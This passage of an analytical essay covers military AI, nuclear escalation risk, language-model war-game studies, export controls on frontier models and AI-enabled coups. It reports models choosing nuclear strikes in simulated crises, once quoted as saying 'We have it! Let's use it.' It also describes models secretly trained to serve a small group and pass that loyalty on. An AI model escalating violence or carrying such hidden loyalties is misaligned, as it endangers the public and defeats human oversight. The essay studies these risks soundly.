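The best-known American system is Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone footage. Officers now use it to combine satellite images, sensor readings and reports on one map, and it proposes targets for them to approve. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version for its own commanders. That July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for military uses of their models. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy includes a project to build AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

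In March 2026, during the fighting with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. He added that people always made the final decision about what to shoot.

Israel's army has used commercial models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, which officers can then check against the army's own targeting systems. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had at one point reached nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers in Xi'an, China, claimed their own DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours for the same work. Their claim doesn't show that Chinese commanders rely on anything similar.

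Governments are more cautious about nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. But before a president decides, officers have to sort the warnings, judge what the enemy intends and draw up the options, and AI could change all of that work even if it has no part in the launch order.

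### Less time to decide

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Officers need several minutes to confirm a warning, which may leave a president less than ten to decide. An AI that confirmed the warning faster would give the president more time.

The trouble starts when both sides speed up their planning. If Chinese staff can compare thousands of plans in under a minute and American commanders need two days, the Americans will worry that they'll lose the battle before they finish planning it. That gives them a reason to let software do more of the planning.

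On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another helped push American share prices down by about 9%, though they recovered most of the loss within the hour. Paul Scharre, who has written two books on military AI, fears a similar accident in war, in which drones or cyber defences on both sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene. Nobody would have the authority to halt both sides, as a stock exchange can when it suspends trading.

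A government might even let a machine decide whether to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system nicknamed Dead Hand, which could pass on the order to launch if a nuclear attack had killed the leadership, though by most accounts a small crew in a bunker still had to send the order. Rendall and colleagues treat Dead Hand as a precedent and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may also be more credible, because fear won't stop a machine from retaliating.

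A reasonable argument for Dead Hand is that leaders who know retaliation is certain don't have to launch at the first warning. But that helps only if the system never mistakes something else for a nuclear attack.

### Too much trust in machine advice

People tend to accept a computer's answer without checking it properly, especially when the computer is usually right. Psychologists call this automation bias. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot missile system mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy jet for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. A Pentagon review later found that the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

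Newer systems can fail in less obvious ways. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press about an Arabic word that can mean either a payment or the grip of a grenade launcher. A machine translated it wrongly, and the people assigned to check the translation missed the error at first. People discussing payments could have ended up on a target list. The officer said he had caught the mistake by chance.

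Checking also gets harder as the volume grows. An officer who approves a few targets a day can look into each one, but one who receives hundreds may only have time to click "approve". Errors can also build up along a chain of analysis. If each of ten linked steps is right 98% of the time, the whole chain is right only 82% of the time. Rendall and colleagues point out that today's models are vulnerable to manipulation, so an enemy may also add errors deliberately.

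### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, missile crews went on higher alert, and the president's emergency command aircraft left the ground without him. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

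The officers' judgement mattered here mainly because they doubted the display. The check was routine, and a well-designed computer could have done it faster, but its designers would have had to foresee that the warning system might show an exercise as a real attack.

The response to the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 depended more on one man. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Relations between the two countries were terrible, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Petrov reported the warnings as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the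 warnings.

Historians disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack, because his superiors could have made their own checks. Petrov had a good sense of what a real attack would look like, which the satellite system lacked. A present-day language model would probably also doubt that a real attack would involve only five missiles, since its training data includes accounts of Petrov, but that is little evidence of how it would handle an alarm unlike any on record.

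How much an officer should trust an alarm depends on when it sounds. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a warning system raises a false alarm once in 1,000 nights and never misses a real attack. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 100,000, only about one alarm in 100 is real, and an officer should be very sceptical. In a severe crisis the chance might rise to 1 in 100 a night, and then about nine alarms in ten would be real. An officer would therefore have much less reason to doubt a false alarm during a crisis, when believing it would do the most harm.

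### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

James Fearon has good reasons to doubt that AI could let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. But a government in a crisis has to act on its fears, and it may not be sure he's right.

Suppose a government counts peace as no loss and suffering a first strike as a loss of 100. If it strikes first, its rival's surviving submarines will retaliate, so it loses 90. It should strike first only if it thinks there is more than a 90% chance that its rival is about to attack. If AI can find most of the submarines, so that the government loses only 50 by striking first, that threshold falls to 50%.

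The rival can do this calculation too. It knows that the other government now needs less evidence to attack, so it becomes more afraid and more willing to strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling compared the problem to a householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

In the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state could feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Governments can reduce the danger well before a crisis by making their weapons harder to find. Doing this once a crisis has begun is risky, because a rival may see submarines leaving port as preparation for an attack.

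### Disagreement about who is stronger

Fearon's 1995 article on the causes of war gave another reason governments sometimes fail to settle, besides the worry that a rising state will break its promises. Governments may disagree about who would win a war, and each has reasons to hide its weaknesses or exaggerate its strength.

Suppose countries A and B are in a dispute over something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If A thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and will accept any settlement that gives it more. If B thinks the chances are even, it expects 40. They can agree, because their demands add up to 90. But if A thinks its chance is 70% and B thinks its own is 60%, A wants at least 60 and B at least 50. No division of 100 can satisfy both, so they fight, although at least one of them must be too optimistic.

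AI could easily cause this kind of disagreement. Governments can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that even experts' measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. One side may also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has broken into its networks. The rival can't correct the mistake by revealing the break-in, because the first side would then repair the damage.

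This route is much less likely to lead straight to nuclear war. If each side expected a war to do it 80 in damage instead of 10, even the two optimists would settle. The danger is a war that both governments expect to win and keep small. A fight over Taiwan could start that way, and the losing side would then have to decide whether to accept defeat or escalate.

### Language models in simulated crises

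Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a crisis. The best-known early experiment is in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Eight copies of the same model each governed a country with its own history and aims. Over 14 turns, they sent messages and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, each in ten games for each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

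All five models escalated, sometimes very suddenly, and they built up their forces even from a neutral start. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.2% of their actions. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, used them in about 7%, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

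Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran longer contests between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced a move and chose its actual move from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that it was accidental.

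At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. Payne's main text attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to simulated accidents, though some footnotes say the model chose all-out war. No model ever picked any of the eight options that involved concession or surrender. When one side threatened to use or used a nuclear weapon, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

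GPT-5.2 also escalated much further when a game had a deadline. It won six of the eight games with deadlines, but was cautious in the four without them and lost them all to the other models. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a test without time pressure would have made this model look much safer than it was.

The rules probably explain much of the violence. Territory went to whichever side escalated more, a large enough gain won the game, and deaths did not affect who won, so a model that used nuclear weapons may simply have been playing well. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and at least one scenario included a warning that an opportunity might not come again.

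Nuclear use was much rarer in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight models for advice on single decisions. International relations experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios for the escalation section, and the researchers put real countries into them. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

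The number of decisions per game explains part of the gap between the two experiments. Payne's games involved about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If a model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2% of decisions, and each decision were independent, nearly half of the games would include a nuclear attack.

The models' answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and neither in others. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy, and the researchers had no human answers for comparison.

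The language a game is run in can also affect whether a model launches a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models that they were advising a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Five of the nine models launched nearly every time in every language. Launching was a winning move, as in Payne's games, but here it also carried no risk.

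*Human vs. Machine* (2024) is more useful because it compares language models with people, though it used older models. It gave the models and human experts the same fictional conflict between the United States and China, and found that they agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or just list the team's moves. The models also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and preferences.

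We can't infer from these experiments how likely a government is to start a nuclear war. Real leaders have advisers who disagree, allies who object and families who live in the target cities, and they don't score points for territory. But the games show that a model's advice can change with the deadline, the language or the wording of its instructions, and sometimes for no visible reason. A defence ministry that tested a model in a calm exercise would therefore know little about the advice the model would give in a crisis.

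### How small risks add up

Nobody knows the chance of a nuclear war in a given year. If it were 1% every year, the chance of getting through 50 years without one would be 0.99^50, or about 61%, and the chance of at least one war would be about 39%.

If AI doubled the yearly risk to 2% for only five years, the 50-year figure would rise to about 42%. If the risk stayed at 2% for all 50 years, the figure would be about 64%. A brief dangerous period therefore adds much less to the total risk than a lasting change in how armed forces make decisions, unless it is extremely dangerous.

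The calculation uses the same risk for every year, but the real risk is probably concentrated in a few crises. The risk can also fall, as it presumably did when the Cold War ended. The long record without a nuclear war is some evidence, though not very strong, that the yearly risk is low. Even at 1% a year, there would have been about a 46% chance of getting from 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, to 2026 without a nuclear war.

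### Whether AI could prevent mistakes

Better information has prevented mistakes before. Satellites showed the United States that the missile gap did not exist, and independent radars helped expose the false alarms. AI could compare data from many more sensors at once and learn to recognise sunlight on clouds. It doesn't get tired or frightened. Rendall and colleagues, who mostly stress the dangers, accept that AGI might be less prone to the errors and emotions that distort human decisions, and might help monitor arms control agreements.

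In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that crises usually escalate because rivals misread each other's signals and limits, and she blames this uncertainty for the repeated crises between 1945 and 1962. She thinks an AGI could simulate how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade and warn leaders about effects they had overlooked. Governments and companies would build their own systems but test them with common methods. If both sides' systems predicted roughly the same consequences, their leaders would be less likely to surprise each other. Kreps therefore wants to shorten the uncertain period before AGI arrives.

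Her argument depends on how much safer the world would be after AGI, as an invented example shows. Suppose a slow approach to AGI carries a 2% risk of war each year for 20 years, or about 33% in total. A fast approach carries a 4% risk each year for five years, after which AGI lowers the yearly risk to 1%. The total over the same 20 years is about 30%, so the fast approach is slightly better. But if AGI lowers the yearly risk only to 2%, the total is about 40%, and the fast approach is clearly worse.

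Payne's games offer some evidence on this, though only for models well short of AGI. The models usually predicted their opponents' behavior fairly well, but failed when it mattered most. In one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons, since it often threatened more than it carried out. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack that same turn. Better forecasting might not help much against a rival that behaves differently when desperate.

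Her proposal also depends on openness, and she admits that a country that shares information while its rival stays secretive could end up worse off. A race makes this problem worse, because each side has more to hide. Anthropic has already withheld evidence from a published assessment to avoid helping its competitors. Shared simulations seem worth trying however fast AI develops, but they are a weak reason to develop it faster.

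### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made some commitment of this kind.

On 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the broader military use of AI. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By "SI", or superintelligence, he meant AI in general. In the same interview he described the agreement as covering "major" military actions and operations, which is a much narrower promise. It might allow a drone to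 pick its own target in a skirmish, which the first version might prohibit.

China's official account was vaguer. According to Rediff (2026), the state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That could refer to weapons, commercial models or both.

Neither the Lima statement nor Bessent's account includes a way for either side to check whether the other is keeping its word, and one would be hard to devise. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether an officer or a program chose the target. The two sides have also not said what counts as human control. A general who has eight seconds to approve a machine's recommendation, rather than an hour to question it, may not be in control of the decision.

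The promises are still useful because officers and officials in both countries can cite them when arguing against automating a launch decision. Neither side gives up much by keeping them. But they don't cover the analysis that reaches a leader before the decision, where most of the risks from AI lie.

### What a nuclear war would destroy

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. The nuclear powers now have roughly 12,000 warheads, most of them far more powerful. Researchers at Princeton University simulated a war between NATO and Russia in 2019 and estimated that it would kill 34 million people and injure 57 million within a few hours, not counting later deaths from fallout.

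Famine could kill many more. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests in countries that had no part in the war. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated these effects in *Nature Food* in 2022.

| War | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small weapons | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
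| India and Pakistan, larger weapons | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and their allies | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These cases do not include a war between the United States and China. China had at least 600 warheads by the mid-2020s and has been adding to them quickly, so such a war could involve more weapons than the one in the middle row. Its effects would depend heavily on the targets.

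The famine figures are much less certain than their precision suggests. They depend on how many weapons hit cities, how well those cities burn and how much soot rises above the rain clouds that would wash it out. A 2018 study at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a small war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would get that high. Robock and others answered that the area it simulated had too little to burn. A 2025 review by the US National Academies found large gaps in what scientists know about the fires, the soot and the effects on food.

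People's behaviour adds more uncertainty. Xia and her colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food. Continued trade, or a quick switch to crops that tolerate cold, could save a great many lives. But the estimates leave out deaths from the collapse of hospitals, power grids and fertiliser supplies, and there could be very many of those.

Even if the famine estimate for the largest war were ten times too high, more than 500 million people would starve, in addition to those killed directly. At that scale, small changes in the risk matter. If a nuclear war between great powers would kill a billion people, a military AI system that raised the yearly chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point would add a million expected deaths a year.

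## Who gains and who loses power

An AI race could change who holds power even if it never led to a war. Power could shift between states, between governments and companies, and between rulers and citizens, so a country could gain power while most of its citizens lost it. For example, if American companies built the best AI in the world, the United States might gain power relative to China while Congress lost power to the companies, or while voters lost power to a president who controlled the systems.

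### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Many people who want to win the race assume that the first country to build the best AI will gain the most from it. Scholars have long argued something similar about new industries, that a country leading a fast-growing one, as Britain led cotton textiles, earns large profits before others can copy it and uses those profits to build wider economic and military strength.

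Jeffrey Ding disagrees in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), arguing that lasting economic leadership depends more on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which improve work in almost every industry. They take decades to have their full effect because companies have to reorganise around them. When factories first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. In Ding's theory, a country rises by making such changes more widely than its rivals, even if another country invented the technology.

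He tests this on three industrial revolutions.

| Period | The industry that drew attention | The technology that spread | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1780 to 1840 | British cotton textiles | Iron machinery | Britain, which had many skilled mechanics, became the leading economy |
| About 1870 to 1914 | German chemicals | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | The United States overtook Britain, and Germany did not take the lead |
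| About 1960 to 2000 | Japanese electronics and memory chips | Computers | The United States stayed ahead of Japan |

In the second case, before 1914, Germany made most of the world's synthetic dyes and had some of the world's best scientists. American manufacturers applied methods from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and then cars. American colleges also trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who could adapt a method from one industry to another. Ding thinks this broad supply of skills matters more than a few brilliant inventors.

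A country that starts using AI first can quickly lose its lead if its companies adopt it more slowly than a rival's. In a hypothetical example, country A starts two years before country B, but 2% of A's companies adopt AI each year, compared with 6% of B's. B catches up one year after it starts. Ten years after A started, 48% of B's companies use AI, compared with 20% of A's.

Ding's evidence comes from only three cases, and the British one doesn't separate the two theories very well because Britain led in both textiles and machinery. In that case, Ding has to rely on when growth came and how many industries shared in it. AI might also need fewer trained people than earlier technologies if it can teach its users or do the engineering itself. And the theory concerns economic leadership over decades. If superintelligence let one state dominate all its rivals within a year, how widely AI had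 spread through the economy would hardly matter.

AI adoption figures do not show a clear winner so far. In the United States, the share of companies using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The Bureau doesn't survey Chinese companies, and estimates of how many Chinese people use AI differ widely. China's official internet research centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Microsoft estimated that only about 15% of working-age people in China used it in the first half of that year, compared with about 26% in the United States. Microsoft's estimate starts from its own customers' data, which may be a poor guide to China.

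China is well ahead in installing factory robots. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Many of these robots use little AI, but AI may be easier to add to factories that already have robots and engineers. Ding has been sceptical about China. In a 2023 article, he found that it ranked on average around 14th in the world on measures of innovation but only around 47th on measures of how well it spreads technology. The AI Plus programme is partly an attempt to fix this, and it aims for 70% adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. Officials can meet such a target with software that nobody finds useful, so productivity will be a better measure of the programme's success.

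Ding's theory also assumes a country can obtain a technology someone else invented. A manufacturer that bought an American machine tool could keep it and take it apart, but a company that uses an AI model over the internet loses the model if its owner cuts off access.

### How middle powers depend on others

Middle powers, such as Canada, Japan and Brazil, are states with influence but no AI developers that can match the leading American and Chinese ones. They can get much of the benefit of AI by renting foreign models and buying foreign chips, but two American decisions in 2026 showed how dependent this leaves them on the United States.

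On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter required the company to get permission before letting any foreign national use either model, wherever that person was, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The two models are the same underlying system, but Fable 5 has more safeguards and was open to the public. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality.

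The government gave Anthropic no detailed reasons for the order. According to *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026), the company believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

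Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to deal with the security risks and work with the government on standards for future models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

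A government that can cut off foreign users over a security flaw could also do it in a trade dispute, though nothing suggests that the Commerce Department meant its June order to put pressure on allies. The order also hurt the United States, because American customers lost the models too. That would give a president some reason to hesitate before doing it again. If AI companies learn to check their users' nationality, a later order could cut off only foreigners, which would make it a more tempting threat.

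Companies can also cut off customers without being ordered to. In September 2025 Anthropic barred majority-Chinese-owned firms worldwide from buying its AI services, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. An executive told the Financial Times that the ban could cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

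The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent those chips in data centres elsewhere, such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) closed much of this gap with a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in late 2024, took about two months on 2,048 chips of similar speed. On 750 chips it would have taken about five months. The limit would slow even a training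 run that is fairly small by today's standards, though a Chinese company could still rent enough power to run a finished model for many customers.

The rule also affects chips that are already abroad. A foreign data centre needs American permission to start using them to give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). So a Malaysian business that has bought its chips and installed them in Malaysia still can't choose all its customers freely.

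Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced AI chips, because the US government thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are made, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean one can. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that buyers in the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except for deals among approved companies, and that a related part of the rule immediately disrupts chip designers in Israel, a close American ally.

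A good argument for the rule is that controls on selling chips to China achieve much less if China can rent the same chips in a neighbouring country. The rule doesn't ban American chips in allied countries' data centres, and it formally repeals a stricter, never-enforced Biden administration plan that would have required licences almost everywhere. But it lets the US government decide who can rent computing power in other countries and gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

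### What middle powers can do

The cheapest way for a government to protect itself against losing access to an American AI model is to keep a backup. It can download an open-weight model, run it on its own computers and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Suppose the best American model is worth 100 a year to a country, and an open model would be worth 80. If the United States cuts off access, a country with the open model ready loses 20 a year, while one without a backup loses 100 a year until it finds a replacement. The threat of a cutoff is therefore only a fifth as strong against the prepared country.

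Keeping an open model as a backup reduces one dependence but may add another, because many of the best open models come from China. Chinese developers can't take back a downloaded model, but they can stop releasing new ones. They could also hide faults in a model. A country also needs chips to run the backup, so it has to buy them before a crisis starts.

Middle powers could also build their own models. France has Mistral, whose models trail the leaders but are useful for many tasks. The European Union plans to help pay for several very large data centres. Matching the American companies would cost far more than most countries could afford. A model good enough for hospitals, tax offices and the armed forces is a more reasonable aim, especially if several countries share the cost.

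A few middle powers supply something the leaders need. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling the machines that make the most advanced chips, and South Korea could withhold fast memory. These threats would be hard to carry out. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington some say over their sale, and South Korea relies on American troops for its defence. The threats are more believable if several suppliers agree in advance to respond together when a leader cuts one of them off.

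Ding's theory suggests that middle powers should concentrate on using AI well rather than inventing it. Some already do. Microsoft estimates that about 60% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use generative AI, a far higher share than in the United States. But the more widely a country uses AI, the more it stands to lose if someone cuts off its access, so the countries that follow this advice most successfully also have the greatest need for a backup.

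### Governments and the companies

The US government exercised its power over foreigners' access to AI through a private company, and it is not obvious which of the two controls the systems. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested this. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

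In March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government usually keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. News Anyway says it was reportedly the first time the government had publicly applied it to an American company. Trump also told the whole federal government to stop working with Anthropic. The company sued in two courts. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked Hegseth's decision, but an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it. The California lawsuit was still ongoing in early July.

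The Pentagon's best argument is that nobody elected Anthropic's managers, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon. A supplier that can forbid some uses of its product shares in military decisions, and a general would not want to discover those limits in the middle of a battle. Anthropic could answer that no company has to sell a product for every legal purpose, and that surveillance law predates machines that could read everyone's messages. Both arguments are reasonable, but the Pentagon could have bought from someone else if it disliked the terms. With the supply chain label, it went well beyond that and used a security law to punish Anthropic for the terms the company had asked for.

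The Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement within about a day of the break with Anthropic and said it contained similar limits. One company's refusal restrains a government only if the others refuse too. If four companies could do the same work and each independently had a 70% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only 24% of the time. In practice, companies watch one another, so a government that punishes the first refusal can make the next less likely.

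Companies still have some power because they own the models and employ the people who understand them. In June Lutnick had to negotiate with Anthropic's executives because officials could stop Fable 5 from operating but couldn't improve its safeguards themselves. If a government took over a laboratory by force, many of the researchers might leave.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence seems to leave the companies in charge. They are to arrange their own safety controls and audits, with oversight from a board committee. Trump called the promises morally binding, but they have no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). A company that broke them would face bad publicity and might anger the president, but the Accord itself sets no penalty.

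The government has much more power outside the Accord. After the June order, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners the administration had approved. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Sam Altman said the government had asked for this. In November the Commerce Department removed its general export control on AI model weights, as Holland & Knight note, but it had shown in June that it could restrict a particular model with a letter.

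Officials therefore control these companies mainly through requests, contracts and private orders. That can be sensible when a new model is dangerous and Congress is slow, but outsiders often can't tell what a company has agreed to or why. A published law would apply equally to companies that support the president and those that don't, and a judge could check whether officials had followed it. Under the current system, a company has good reason to keep the president happy, which gives the president power that neither voters nor Congress knowingly granted.

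### How a small group could seize power

A president or general can't take over a country alone, because other people have to guard the parliament building, arrest opponents, run the television stations and collect taxes. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside anyway and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. Yoon disputed this.

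*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues in five steps that AI could remove this protection. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, also discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

1. Anyone who wants to seize power, or keep it illegally, needs the cooperation of many people.
2. Those people can refuse, and leaders who expect them to refuse may not try.
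3. Advanced AI could do the work of soldiers, police officers, officials, hackers and strategists.
4. Whoever trains or commands the AI can make it obey them personally.
5. A small group could then seize power without persuading many others to help.

A simple calculation shows how much the third step matters. Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all 20 will obey only about 1% of the time. If machines replace 15 of them, all five who remain will obey about 33% of the time. In practice, officers don't decide independently. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup tend to join whichever side they expect to win. Machines could therefore help a plot even before they replaced most of the army, by leading the remaining officers to expect it to succeed.

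Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could give a few people this kind of control. A head of state could order that military and government AI systems obey him rather than the law. People inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them but behave normally for everyone else. If that model helped train the next one, it might pass on that loyalty. Finally, a few people could have a much better AI than anyone else and use it to plan, hack or design weapons that nobody else was ready to defend against.

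Putting a secret loyalty into an AI model has no close historical parallel. A plotter who recruits 500 officers will probably recruit one who reveals the plot, whereas a loyalty put into one model could be present in every copy, including those used by the army, the police and the tax office. The engineers who installed the copies might not know about it.

An elected leader could use AI to concentrate power gradually, without a coup, by watching opponents, finding legal excuses to prosecute them and replacing civil servants who object. Each step might look minor. Rulers might also come to need their citizens less. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that authoritarian governments with a lot of oil revenue tend to last longer. A government that got most of its income from automated companies might similarly have less reason to keep workers and taxpayers content.

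The third step is still a forecast. In 2026 armed forces use AI to find targets and draft plans, but people still hold territory, repair vehicles and guard prisoners, so a ruler still needs an army. Surveillance and office work are much closer to automation. The early danger is probably that a leader could do more with fewer cooperative officials, though soldiers could still refuse orders.

### What a race adds

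A race gives governments legitimate reasons to do things that would also help someone plotting to seize power. Laboratories have to keep spies out, so they let fewer employees see how they train their best models. That protects the models from China, but it leaves fewer people who might notice if a model was secretly loyal to one person or group. The government may also keep the strongest models for itself and a few partners, because a model that can find software flaws could help criminals or a rival. That would create the unequal access that Davidson and his co-authors worry about.

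The limits on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 were mild versions of this. Officials chose or approved some of the organisations that could use the newest models. They had a plausible reason, but a less scrupulous administration could use the same arrangement to give its friends better AI.

Leaders also find it easier to claim emergency powers when a rival seems close. During the dispute with Anthropic, Pentagon officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private companies to help with national defence. If a president believed that China was months from superintelligence, he could try to combine the laboratories into one secret project. This might be the quickest way to win, but it would also put the best models, most of the chips and the people who understand them under one chain of command. Anyone who objected would risk sounding disloyal.

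A race can also give people a reason to resist centralisation. Competing companies have a strong incentive to report a rival's misconduct, and foreign governments would watch a secret American project closely. But they would care more about what the project could do to them than about whether it followed the American constitution.

### Courts, rival companies and open models

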